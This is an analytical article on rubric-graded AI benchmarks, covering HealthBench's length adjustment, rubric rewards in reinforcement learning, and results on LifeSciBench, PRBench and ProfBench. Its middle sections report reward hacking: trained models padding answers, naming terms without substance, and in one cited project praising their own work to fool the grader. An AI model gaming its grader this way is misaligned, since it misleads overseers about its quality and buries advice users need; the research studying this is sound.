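Even a grader that makes no errors can give the less useful answer the higher score. When every criterion is positive, extra text can raise the score but can't lower it. Suppose the doctor had one fact about paracetamol in mind for the warfarin rubric, and the model can't identify it. The model can mention liver damage, alcohol, cold remedies that contain the drug and its effect on warfarin, and one of these will meet the criterion. The user then has to find the advice about ibuprofen in a page of text. The *RubricRobustness* experiments showed that even filler that meets no criterion usually doesn't lower the score.

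### OpenAI's length adjustment

In its system card for GPT-5.5, from April 2026, OpenAI began to adjust HealthBench scores for length. It ran several of its models at different verbosity settings and fitted a straight line to the relation between length and score. An answer of 2,000 characters, or roughly 300 words, keeps its score. Longer answers lose points and shorter ones gain them:

adjusted score = score − rate × (length − 2,000) ÷ 500

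HealthBench Professional, which tests help for clinicians, deducts 1.47 points on a 100-point scale for every 500 characters over a limit of 2,000. GPT-5.5 scored 57.2 before the deduction, with answers averaging 3,818 characters. That is 1,818 characters over the limit, so the penalty is 5.34 points and the adjusted score is about 51.9. OpenAI reports 51.8, presumably because it started from unrounded figures.

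On the original HealthBench the rate is 2.99, and the adjustment changes which model comes first:

| Model | Average length in characters | Score | Adjustment | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | −13.3 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | −5.4 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | −1.9 | 56.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,760 | 56.9 | +1.4 | 58.3 |

GPT-5.1 has the highest score before the length adjustment and the lowest after it. GPT-5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by 1.5 points before the adjustment and trails it by 1.8 after. GPT-5.5's answers were 553 characters longer on average than Astra's, so any deduction above about 1.36 points per 500 characters puts Astra ahead. OpenAI deducts more than twice that.

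The adjustment doesn't always matter this much. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI compares five models on HealthBench Professional, and their order is the same with and without the adjustment.

### Is a uniform penalty fair?

Some of the extra text is useful, and under OpenAI's formula it can still raise the score despite the length penalty. The warning that regular paracetamol strengthens warfarin's effect takes about 150 characters, which would lower the score by 0.9 points at HealthBench's rate. If the warning is worth 2 of the 10 points in the rubric, it adds 20 points to the score for that question. However, the formula unfairly penalizes useful text that no criterion mentions.

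A fixed threshold also ignores what the user asked for. A discharge summary needs more words than an answer about one dose. This matters much more when judging a single answer than when comparing models on the same questions, since all the models then face the same task. The straight-line adjustment also fails at extreme lengths, where it would give a blank answer a 12-point bonus on HealthBench.

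A deeper problem is that the rate at which scores rise with length includes real improvement. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) told two models to give concise, default or detailed answers to 406 clinical cases. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's median answer grew from about 500 to 1,900 characters and Qwen3.8-Max's from about 820 to 2,500. Scores rose by an average of 5.8 points out of 100 per 1,000 characters. The researchers note that the instruction changed the content of the answers as well as their length, so this result doesn't show how much of the gain came from padding and how much from better coverage. Comparisons that use OpenAI's verbosity settings have the same limitation.

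Zhao and colleagues' result is close to OpenAI's 6 points per 1,000 characters on HealthBench, but the match is partly luck because their answers were in Chinese, where a character carries more meaning than a letter. When they applied their slope to ten models, the ranking on cases built from real laboratory reports didn't change. On the simpler cases, Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro lost second place to Kimi-K3.

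Some rubric tests show little or no length effect. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, longer answers to the same exam question tended to score higher, with correlations of .60 to .74. But one family of models wrote answers of about 520 characters and the other about 230, and their average scores were almost equal (0.868 and 0.875). Within a question, the longer answers probably covered more of what the rubric required. The test had only 24 questions, and most had an official answer, so there was less to gain from mentioning everything. *PerceptionRubrics* (2026), a test of image descriptions, found no significant correlation between length and score for Gemini 3.1 Pro and a weak one (.17) for Kimi K2.6.

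Longer answers score higher on open-ended advice, but even there the size of the effect varies. OpenAI's length penalty is 3.92 points per 500 characters on HealthBench Hard but only 0.20 on HealthBench Consensus, where its models already score around 95 and have little room to improve. A rate from one test therefore can't be used on another. The penalty is crude, but it is better than no penalty for ranking chatbots, and OpenAI reports the raw score and length next to the adjusted score, so readers can apply a different rate. Asking clinicians which of two versions of an answer helps them more would give a penalty a firmer basis.

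### How a rubric score becomes a training reward

Length matters more when a model is also trained to increase its score. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, and training makes the more successful kinds more likely. Software can check whether an attempt worked in mathematics and code, but no such check exists for medical advice or essays, so researchers have a grader apply a rubric and use the score as the reward.

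A common method, GRPO, has the model write a group of answers to the same prompt, often 8 or 16. Each answer's reward is then compared with the rest of its group:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If four replies to the warfarin question score 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, the average is 0.5 and the advantages are about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training makes the model more likely to write text like the first reply and less likely to write text like the last. A criterion that all four replies meet raises every score equally and doesn't change the advantages, so the model learns only from criteria that some replies meet and others miss.

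Training a model with rubric rewards can work well. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on rubrics for writing, dialogue, medicine and science. Its score rose from 49.2 to 64.6 on WritingBench, from 51.8 to 62.9 on ResearchQA, which tests research questions, and from 26.1 to 31.9 on HealthBench. The gain in writing looks real, because two model judges that saw the answers without any rubric almost never preferred the untrained model. However, rubric rewards were not clearly better than the simpler method of training the model to imitate example answers. Imitation raised the model's average over seven benchmarks from 39.2 to 45.0, while rubric rewards raised it to 45.6.

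### When the reward rises and the answers get worse

A model in training can exploit both errors by the grader and gaps in the rubric. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts. One set of runs used a weak grader, GPT-4o mini, and the other a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the results but played no part in training.

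With the weak grader, the reward kept rising while the panel's scores leveled off. Early in medical training, all three panel models rejected 39% of the criteria, by weight, that the grader had newly marked as met. By the end, they rejected 65%. The HealthBench score rose from 21.4 to 29.3, then fell to 27.7. With the strong grader, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%, and the HealthBench score reached 31.6.

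The most common error, which made up a third of more than 53,000 cases, was accepting an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion. Limiting each criterion to a single requirement therefore matters even more in training than in testing, because the model gets thousands of chances to find the weak criteria.

The strong grader didn't solve the other problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the trained medical model with the original, once with the rubrics and once without. Both methods produced a clear winner on 432 prompts. With the rubrics, the trained model won 373 of them. Without the rubrics, it won 77. The judges also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

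| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Answers had grown from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2% of the weight in a sample of the rubrics was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Longer answers contained more claims, including more false ones.

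The judges were models that were told to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer, which may have biased them against the trained model. Each set-up also ran only once. But the pattern appeared, more weakly, on HealthBench's human-written rubrics, which were not used in training. There, the judges without rubrics preferred the original model in 407 of 718 clear cases, although it scored 21.2 on HealthBench and the trained model scored 30.8.

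OpenAI's length adjustment would have removed most of this gain. The average answer to HealthBench grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters. With a penalty of 2.99 points per 500 characters, the two scores become 20.8 and 22.2, and the gain shrinks from 9.6 points to 1.4. The penalty rate comes from OpenAI's own models, so this is only a rough estimate.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found a steeper decline. It measured the trained medical model on HealthBench's ordinary criteria and on a separate set, held out of training, that reflects a consensus among physicians. The ordinary score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while the score on the physicians' criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told only that a baby had a fever, the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which required that the advice to seek care not be buried in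 the text.

The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to see how each change affected the reward. Naming a relevant item without discussing it added 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the score by only 0.9 points, and recommending a needless, risky test didn't lower it at all. Under this scoring, a model gains more by adding terms than by getting the decision right.

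### Remedies

Shorter answers seem like the natural fix, but they barely helped. The table shows what happened on medical questions when *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* changed one thing at a time:

| Training | Physicians' held-out criteria | Ordinary criteria |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Usual weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
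| Same criteria, in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

In the grouped versions, an answer must meet every criterion in a small, related group to get any of the group's points. An answer about warfarin might have to advise against ibuprofen and say when a headache needs emergency care, and a reminder to drink water could no longer make up for missing either. A failure clause is a penalty criterion that cancels a whole group's points, for example if the answer delays urgent care. Removing these clauses lowered the score on the physicians' criteria from 36.8 to 34.5.

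The paper attributes the decline to the weighted sum, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues attribute it to what the rubrics leave out. The table supports both explanations. Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the loss, so the weighted sum matters. Most of the loss remained, however, and neither grouping nor failure clauses returned the model to its starting level. Imitating example answers did, bringing the model's score on the physicians' criteria to 66.3, but it lowered the score on MedQA, a multiple-choice medical exam, from 65.2 to 59.5.

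Penalty criteria can also target known tricks. Mahmoud and colleagues cite a 2025 project in which models added praise for their own work to fool the grader, and the researchers wrote criteria to penalize this. This works only for tricks someone has noticed, and listing every way an answer can mislead is much harder than listing the facts it should contain.

Other remedies change the criteria used in training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random part of the rubric at each step so the model can't rely on any single criterion. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training begins. Other researchers revise the rubric as the model changes, because criteria written in advance miss faults that appear only later.

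Training can also favor the wrong answer if the rubric can't tell a very good answer from one that only looks thorough. Once most attempts meet the basic requirements, those requirements cancel out when the attempts are compared, and the model learns from the remaining differences. Mahmoud and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found faulty rewards to be an acute problem among the highest-scoring answers. Criteria that separate excellent answers from good ones address this weakness.

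Scores on held-out criteria can show when to stop training. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, retrained medical models lost 20 points on the physicians' criteria within the first 50 of 300 training steps. The reward alone would not have revealed this drop. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no second grader. The model writes answers with the rubric in its instructions, and the researchers calculate how likely the model would have been to write the same text without the rubric. In all four main runs, this likelihood peaked within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. With the weak grader, the training reward was still rising at or near the end of training.

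### What training does to rubrics as tests

Once a model has been trained to score well on a rubric, that rubric is no longer an independent test of it. New questions and criteria help less than one might expect. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on one collection of rubrics and tested it on another. Its score still rose, but judges working without rubrics slightly preferred the answers it gave before training. The model had learned habits that raise scores on rubrics in general, such as listing more facts and adding disclaimers.

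Another of their results suggests how much of a rubric score depends on guessing what the rubric's writer wanted. With the medical criteria in its instructions, the untrained 7B model earned 75% of the points, compared with 25% when given only the question. Training with the weak grader raised the score without the criteria to 38% at most. The model could already produce most of what the rubrics required, but left much of it out when it wasn't given the criteria. Leaked criteria would therefore inflate a score far more than training did here.

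Developers who publish rubric scores should say whether they trained on similar rubrics and name the collection those came from. They should also report at least one other type of measure, such as blind comparisons by people who haven't seen the criteria. If the rubric score rises and the other measure doesn't, the model has probably become better at satisfying rubrics rather than at answering.

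## What does a high score show, and what does it leave out?

Suppose none of these problems arises. The rubric is sound, the grader makes few errors, and nobody has trained the model on similar criteria. A high score then means that the model wrote most of what the experts wanted to read. People usually want to conclude more than that, for example that the model knows biology or could do part of a biologist's job. How far a written answer supports such conclusions depends on the ability in question:

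| Ability | Evidence in a written answer | What the grader can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | Direct: the answer states the fact or doesn't | Whether the model remembered it or looked it up |
| Producing exact output | Direct: the number or sequence matches the expected one | Whether it works when someone uses it |
| Communicating clearly | Direct for structure and wording | Whether readers understand it |
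| Reasoning over supplied text | Direct for the conclusion, only a description of the steps | Whether the model reached the conclusion by those steps |
| Judging what matters | Partly direct: the important points are there | Whether the model knew they were important or listed everything |
| Using files correctly | Indirect: the results agree with the file | How the model obtained them |
| Carrying out the work | None, only a plan or a report | Whether the work would succeed |

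The last row is easy to overlook when a rubric is full of practical steps. In LifeSciBench's brain-imaging task, an answer earns two points for recommending brain tissue as a positive control, a sample that should show the stain if the method works. The task involves no staining, so the points show that the model can identify the need for a control, but not that it would detect a failed one.

An answer can earn a high score and still be useless, even when the task calls for exact output. Another LifeSciBench task asks for primers, short pieces of DNA, that will let three longer pieces join in a fixed order. The rubric has 100 points, including criteria that Liu and colleagues leave out of the printed version, and an answer loses 6 points if one primer has the wrong joining end. An answer with only that mistake would score 94% and pass easily, but the pieces probably wouldn't join.

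### LifeSciBench's results

Liu and colleagues tested five models, which were free to search the internet:

| Model | Average score | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Rosalind | 57.6% | 36.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.9% | 25.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.5% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.9% | 20.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 39.9% | 13.0% |

These are no longer the best models. According to the software company Vellum, GPT-6 Astra has since scored 60.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol 59.9%, but the detailed breakdowns cover only the original five models.

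GPT-Rosalind had the highest average on 386 of the 750 tasks. Gemini, which came third overall, was the sole leader on 214. These were often difficult tasks that called for exact outputs or work with sequences and structures. Some of these wins must be luck, since a point or two can decide a task. Still, a scientist choosing a model for one kind of work should not rely on the overall ranking alone.

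OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) gives pass rates for different kinds of task. "Translation" here means connecting laboratory results to the treatment of patients:

| Kind of task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-Rosalind |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 29.9% | 45.1% |
| With files or links | 21.9% | 28.1% |
| Scientific communication | 56.3% | 71.1% |
| Translation | 36.8% | 57.7% |
| Design, optimization and prediction | not given | 30.7% |
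| Analysis | not given | 30.3% |
| Answer is a DNA construct | not given | 27.3% |
| Answer is a sequence or structure | not given | 24.0% |
| Answer is a number | not given | 14.8% |

The models do best when they explain or weigh evidence for an expert reader. GPT-Rosalind averaged 71.8% on communication and 71.2% on translation. The communication result is uncertain because that category has only nine tasks.

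Models do much worse when a task requires an exact answer. OpenAI suggests that stricter grading may explain some of the gap, since a small calculation or formatting error can push an answer below the pass mark. This could plausibly explain the low pass rates, but it explains the lack of progress less convincingly. GPT-Rosalind scored 8.6 points higher than GPT-5.5 on criteria about explaining mechanisms and 7.9 points higher on designing experiments, but only 0.1 points higher on constructing something. Both models were graded on the same criteria, and these scores don't depend on the pass mark.

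On 109 tasks, about one in seven, GPT-Rosalind earned at least half the points but rarely passed. OpenAI attributes such results to a missed constraint, the wrong evidence, an incomplete calculation, or reasoning that never leads to a useful decision. An expert might still save time by starting from one of these answers, but would first have to find out what is wrong with it, and the score doesn't measure that effort.

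### How much room is left?

Liu and colleagues also counted how often any of the five models succeeded on each task. The groups overlap:

| Group | Definition | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model passes | No attempt by any model passed | 171 | 22.8% |
| Only one model passes | Exactly one model had a passing attempt | 93 | 12.4% |
| Hard | The best pass rate was below 20% | 261 | 34.8% |
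| Very hard | As above, and the best score was below 50% | 167 | 22.3% |
| Easy | At least three models passed half the time or more | 148 | 19.7% |
| Very easy | At least three models passed 70% of the time or more | 87 | 11.6% |

By this count, the benchmark was far from exhausted in June 2026. On more than half of the tasks, even the best model passed less than half the time. But excluding the very hard tasks leaves 94 hard ones on which the best model already earned at least half the points. Modest improvements could turn many of these into passes.

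A model can also fail a task because the rubric is faulty or requires something a good scientist would leave out, so not every failure shows room for improvement. The cervical cancer rubric, for example, gives credit for targets the prompt didn't ask for. Liu and colleagues give no scores for human scientists, so it isn't clear how many of the 171 unpassed tasks a qualified person would pass. Having specialists attempt a sample of them would help distinguish hard tasks from those with bad rubrics.

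### Law, finance and consulting

PRBench, the test of legal and financial questions described earlier, is similar in size, with 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria. Akyürek and colleagues tested 20 models in 2025, and the best scored 51% on finance and 50% on law. Their abstract gives lower figures, 39% and 37%, for "Hard" subsets. These subsets contain the tasks on which the 20 models did worst, so those models were bound to score low, and their scores are weak evidence of how hard professional work is in general.

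The paper's more useful finding is that models with similar total scores can have very different weaknesses. On a group of criteria about international corporate tax law, GPT-5 scored 64% and Grok-4 scored 16%. The models were generally better at following instructions and giving practical advice than at showing how they reached their conclusions. Akyürek and colleagues say that models often reach the right answer through incomplete reasoning, but the grader sees only the written explanation, and the model may have taken steps it didn't write down. An incomplete explanation is still a fault for a lawyer who has to check the answer.

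*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) contains 80 tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. Professionals wrote them to resemble work they might give a junior colleague, and each calls for a report of several pages. Writing a task and its rubric and grading three answers took a professional 10 to 20 hours. The tested models received the source documents with the prompt. GPT-5 scored highest, at 65.9%, but its results ranged from 49.3% in physics to 80.0% in consulting, so its average is a poor guide to how it would do in any one of these fields.

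The best scores on the three benchmarks have ended up close together:

| Benchmark | Best score at launch | Best later score |
|---|---|---|
| LifeSciBench | 57.6% (June 2026) | 60.3% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| PRBench, law | 50% (November 2025) | 61.2% (Muse Spark 1.3, December 2026) |
| PRBench, finance | 51% (November 2025) | 59.5% (Muse Spark 1.3, October 2026) |
| ProfBench, with documents | 65.9% (2025) | no comparable result |

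The later PRBench scores come from Scale Labs, Scale AI's benchmark site. NVIDIA last updated its *ProfBench* leaderboard for the version with source documents in September 2025. The leaderboard's 2026 results are for models that receive only the prompt.

Similar percentages on different benchmarks can reflect different levels of competence. PRBench takes points away for errors, while ProfBench only adds up the criteria an answer meets. LifeSciBench allows web searches, but PRBench's main results don't use them. Agreement among experts also differs between benchmarks. When two experts graded the same answers to 101 PRBench tasks, their agreement (kappa) was 0.59, about the same as the automatic grader's agreement with them. On a sample from ProfBench, a similar statistic for several graders was 0.91. Graders may agree more easily on ProfBench because most of its criteria concern whether a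 report states one particular thing.

Answer length affects scores less on ProfBench than on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues set GPT-5 to write briefly, normally or at length. Its answers averaged 3,732 characters and scored 62.2% when brief, 5,388 characters and 65.2% when normal, and 7,133 characters and 66.3% when long. Going from brief to normal added about 0.9 points per 500 characters, less than a third of OpenAI's length deduction on HealthBench.

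### A high legal score and legal work

In the current PRBench ranking for law, GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models available, scores 43.1%, while GPT-5 from 2025 scores 49.0%. The newer model seems unlikely to know less law.

Surge AI's *DAYJOB* has a legal test in which AI agents work out what a client needs and produce the finished documents. GPT-6.2 Astra leads it with 41.4%. The eight models at the top of that ranking appear in almost the opposite order on PRBench:

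| Model | DAYJOB: Law | PRBench, law |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 41.4% | 43.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36.6% | 48.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 32.7% | 43.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 31.6% | 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26.8% | 51.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 26.5% | 49.0% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 26.2% | 57.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 23.7% | 55.3% |

The rank correlation is −.88, but it is based on eight models from three companies, chosen because they lead one of the two tests. Four are from OpenAI, so the table mostly reflects one difference between OpenAI's models and the rest. The two tests also used different reasoning settings for some models. The table shows that a PRBench score is an unsafe basis for choosing an agent to handle a case, but it doesn't show that legal knowledge harms legal work.

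Answer length may be part of the reason. OpenAI's newer models write shorter answers on HealthBench, where their unadjusted scores have also fallen, and PRBench doesn't adjust for length. But length can't be the whole explanation, because in the original PRBench results the longest answers were nearly twice as long as the highest-scoring ones. Comparing the lengths of the newer models' answers would be a simple test of this explanation.

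### Is knowledge still the bottleneck?

Liu and colleagues think the models struggle more with using files correctly, producing exact outputs and reaching complete decisions than with biology itself. They write that the models' limitations "are not simply gaps in biological knowledge". GPT-Rosalind's drop from 45.1% on text-only tasks to 28.1% on tasks with files or links seems to support this.

But GPT-Rosalind also fails 54.9% of the time on text-only tasks. If it did as well on tasks with files, its overall pass rate would rise from 36.1% to only 45.1%. Its lead over GPT-5.5 is also larger on text-only tasks than on tasks with files, 15.2 points compared with 6.2, so the text-only tasks were evidently not saturated.

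The comparison between the two groups isn't fair, either, because they contain different tasks. Those with files may need more steps or require exact numbers more often. Each model also received the files through its own interface, so a technical problem with a large file would look like poor scientific reasoning. A fairer experiment would ask the same questions twice, once with the file and once with its relevant contents written out in the prompt.

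Internet access makes "knowledge" harder to define. A model that can search doesn't have to remember a published fact, but it has to realize that the fact matters. Two of the sample tasks that come without files show how much can depend on this:

- One asks for a critique of a study of DNA methylation, a kind of chemical mark on DNA, in liver disease. Of the 68 points, 10 are for naming a particular quality-control method and 12 for naming a column in the technical documentation that the analyst must check. An answer that met every other criterion would score 67.6% and fail.
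- The other is the task about an antibody for Alzheimer's disease. Half of its 72 points depend on recognizing that the antibody's target also has effects outside the brain, which the prompt never mentions.

Liu and colleagues don't report how the models did on these two tasks, so the tasks are examples of what a text-only failure could involve and don't show what usually goes wrong.

Giving models web search had mixed effects on PRBench's Hard subsets, which suggests that missing facts may not be the main problem. Search raised the legal scores of o3 from 35.2% to 39.8% and of Grok 4 Fast from 32.5% to 37.4%. GPT-5's scores changed by about a point or less, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got worse in both law and finance, with Gemini losing 5.9 points in finance. Akyürek and colleagues found that the models that lost points relied too heavily on what they had found instead of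 giving a coherent answer. Each figure comes from one run with a 2025 model, and newer models may search better.

ProfBench results are similar. Even with the source documents, GPT-5 met only 64.4% of the criteria about finding or recalling information, compared with 66.2% of those about reasoning and 65.3% of those about style. These scores suggest that finding or recalling facts was not clearly easier for it than reasoning.

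Access to published facts is therefore probably no longer the main limit, at least for models that can search. Knowing which facts are relevant to a case is still a main limit, and a text-only question can test that. The LifeSciBench results support the claim that files and exact outputs cause additional failures, but not the claim that knowledge has stopped being a problem.

### From test tasks to research

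In their preprint, Liu and colleagues treat a score as evidence of ability on realistic tasks, not as an estimate of the effect on research. One reason is that each model answers once and can't ask what an unclear request means, while scientists who use these systems almost always ask follow-up questions. The tasks are also self-contained, whereas researchers on a real project work with other specialists, generate new data and run out of money or time.

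About 30% of PRBench's tasks are multi-turn conversations, but their histories are fixed, as in MultiChallenge, and the rubric applies only to the last answer.

Files can also be tidier in a test than at work. In November 2026, OpenAI released BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 tasks on interpreting raw laboratory data. *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which OpenAI published with the release, warned that tests built around images selected for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday results. LifeSciBench includes some raw instrument data, so the criticism only partly applies to it. But someone still chose each file because it belonged to a question that experts could agree on, whereas a scientist at the bench may not know whether an odd result is a discovery or a contaminated sample.

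Measuring the effect on people's work requires different evidence, such as uplift studies, which compare people who have AI help with people who don't. OpenAI says the next step is to compare LifeSciBench scores with studies of how models perform in working laboratories over longer periods. Those studies would have to include several models with different scores, because testing only the top-scoring model might show that it helped, but not whether a lower-scoring model would have helped as much.

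## Have knowledge-only chat tests stopped telling models apart?

Whether knowledge-only chat tests are saturated depends partly on what the word means. People use it when a model gets nearly full marks, and also when a test no longer separates the best models. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model "saturates" FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, with a score of 98%. That is saturation in the first sense, but the score doesn't show whether Astra's rivals score 97% or 60%. If they score 60%, the test still separates them from Astra well.

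### An index of saturation

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a test saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest the test allows in practice. If the scores are indistinguishable but could still be far from that limit, the test is stagnated, and it may distinguish between models again when better ones arrive.

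To measure this, they compare the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅, with the error one would expect in such a gap. For a test with n questions:

error = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) ÷ √n]

normalized range R = (s₁ − s₅) ÷ error

saturation index = e^(−R²)

The index is 1 if the five models score the same, 0.37 if the gap equals the error and 0.02 if the gap is twice the error. Values from 0.7 count as high saturation and values from 0.9 as very high. Suppose a test has 400 questions, the best model scores 90% and the fifth scores 86%. The gap is 4 points and the error is 10.3 points, so R is 0.39 and the index is 0.86, which counts as high saturation.

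The inner square root in the first formula strongly affects the result. The ordinary formula divides by n itself, which would give an error of 2.3 points and an index of 0.05, in the "low" category. Akhtar and colleagues used the square root because their tests ranged from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise have dominated. When they tried the ordinary formula, the order of the tests stayed similar (a rank correlation of .92), but only 18.3% of the tests stayed in the same category. The index is therefore reasonable for ranking tests but a poor basis for declaring any one of them saturated.

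It also can't distinguish saturation from stagnation, because the true ceiling of most tests is unknown and it uses the best score so far instead. By that standard, the top model is always at the ceiling.

### Which tests saturate?

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-only tests. Saturation was high or very high in 29 of them and very high in 14. They then checked six hypotheses about the causes:

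| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| Public tests saturate faster than tests with private questions | Not supported, though only 4 tests were private |
| English-only tests saturate faster than multilingual ones | Not supported: they were more saturated, but also 16 months older on average |
| Tests written by people hold out longer than synthetic ones | Partly supported: expert-curated tests were less saturated at similar ages, but the synthetic tests were too new to judge |
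| Multiple choice and other closed formats saturate faster than open-ended answers | Not supported (28 closed tests, 31 open) |
| Older and more widely used tests saturate faster | Partly supported for age, but not for use once age is taken into account |
| Tests built from question templates saturate faster | Not supported |

The effect of age is modest. Among tests less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those older than five years, and this difference wasn't statistically significant on its own. When all the properties were analyzed together, age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors. The result for the number of questions partly follows from the index's definition, which gives longer tests lower values. The result for age is consistent with developers gradually optimizing their models for tests that don't change, but the study can't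 show that this is the cause.

The result on open-ended answers matters most for rubric-based tests. Although it seems to contradict Chandak and colleagues, who found more room for improvement when models had to write their answers instead of choosing them, both findings can be right. Chandak and colleagues changed the format of the same questions, while Akhtar and colleagues compared different tests of different ages. Having to write the answers could lower scores at first, and the top models could still end up with similar scores later.

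The open-ended group presumably also includes coding and mathematics tests, which software can mark exactly, so the result covers much more than rubric-graded tests. Akhtar and colleagues caution that tests with a model as grader need their own error estimates. Their formula treats each answer as right or wrong. Rubric scores with partial credit usually vary less from task to task than right-or-wrong scores, so the formula will tend to overstate their sampling error and make the tests look more saturated than they are. The formula also leaves out the grader's mistakes, and this omission can make the tests look less saturated than they are.

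### Why the limit can be far below 100

Suppose all the criteria in a rubric are positive and have equal weight, and the grader gets 10% of its verdicts wrong in either direction. If a model's answers really meet a share p of the criteria, the model gets credit for 90% of those and, by mistake, for 10% of the others:

observed score = 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

A perfect answer scores 90, and an answer that meets none of the criteria scores 10. Two models whose correct scores are 80 and 75 get 74 and 70, so the gap between them shrinks from 5 points to 4.

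Many graders err more in one direction than the other. With the BIABench grader's error rates (27% wrong passes and 7% wrong failures), the formula becomes 0.27 + 0.66p. A perfect answer scores 93 instead of 90, but a 5-point gap shrinks to 3.3.

Faulty criteria lower the limit further. A second expert disputed about 6% of PRBench's criteria. An ideal answer that failed all of these would score 94 if graded without errors, and about 85 from the grader that is wrong 10% of the time. Coding tests have the same problem even when no model grades them. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's review of SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs. The review found that many of the tasks that models often failed had checks that rejected working solutions.

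Some of what a rubric's writer wants may also be impossible to infer from the question. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, treats this as a general limit and defines a task's reliability ceiling as:

R* = I(X;Y) ÷ H(Y)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the desired output before anyone sees the prompt, and I(X;Y) is the part of that uncertainty the prompt removes. If the prompt removes all of it, R* is 1. Otherwise, the remaining uncertainty comes partly from missing information that somebody could supply, such as whether the father on warfarin has recently fallen, and partly from taste, such as how much detail the reader likes. More information about the task doesn't remove the uncertainty about taste. On this theory, a larger model can't exceed the ceiling, because what's missing isn't in its input.

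As an illustration, Majumdar compared the saturation index with the best scores on different kinds of test. The mathematics tests with high saturation all had nearly perfect top scores. On most of the writing tests and some ambiguous question-answering tests, the top models' scores clustered well below full marks. This fits the theory, although weak models or inconsistent graders could produce the same pattern.

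The theory also measures how much an output reveals about one particular target, whereas any answer that meets a rubric's criteria earns the points, so the ceiling for a rubric could be much higher. Guessing is still a real problem, though. The small model that Mahmoud and colleagues tested on medical questions earned three times as many points when it could see the criteria.

Even with a low ceiling, the better model still scores higher on average if the grader makes the same errors with every model, and a large enough test will detect the smaller gap. But errors that differ between models can distort the ranking, however many tasks the test has. GPT-5's bias toward its own answers on HealthBench, for instance, would cancel the whole 4-point gap in the example above.

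### How large does a difference have to be?

Even with a perfect grader, a model's average depends on which tasks are in the test. If a model's scores on 500 tasks have a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error of its average is 30 ÷ √500, or 1.34 points. The standard error of the difference between two independent runs is √2 times as large, or 1.90 points, and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that, about 3.7 points. If the grader shrinks gaps by a fifth, a true gap of 5 points would be measured as 4, just above the margin, while a true gap of 4 would be measured as 3.2 and could be due to chance.

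Two models usually answer the same tasks, though, and a task that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. It is therefore better to subtract one model's score from the other's on each task and then average the differences, because the difficulty of the tasks largely cancels out. If r is the correlation between the two models' scores across tasks, the differences have a standard deviation of 30 × √(2(1 − r)):

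| Correlation between the models' scores | 95% margin with 500 tasks |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 3.7 points |
| 0.5 | 2.6 points |
| 0.7 | 2.0 points |
| 0.8 | 1.7 points |

A test that looks saturated may still separate two models if their scores are compared task by task, which requires no extra tasks. Detecting a gap of 1.3 points would take about 4,100 tasks if the runs were independent, but only about 1,200 with paired scores and a correlation of 0.7. Outsiders can do this calculation only if the developer publishes each model's score on each task.

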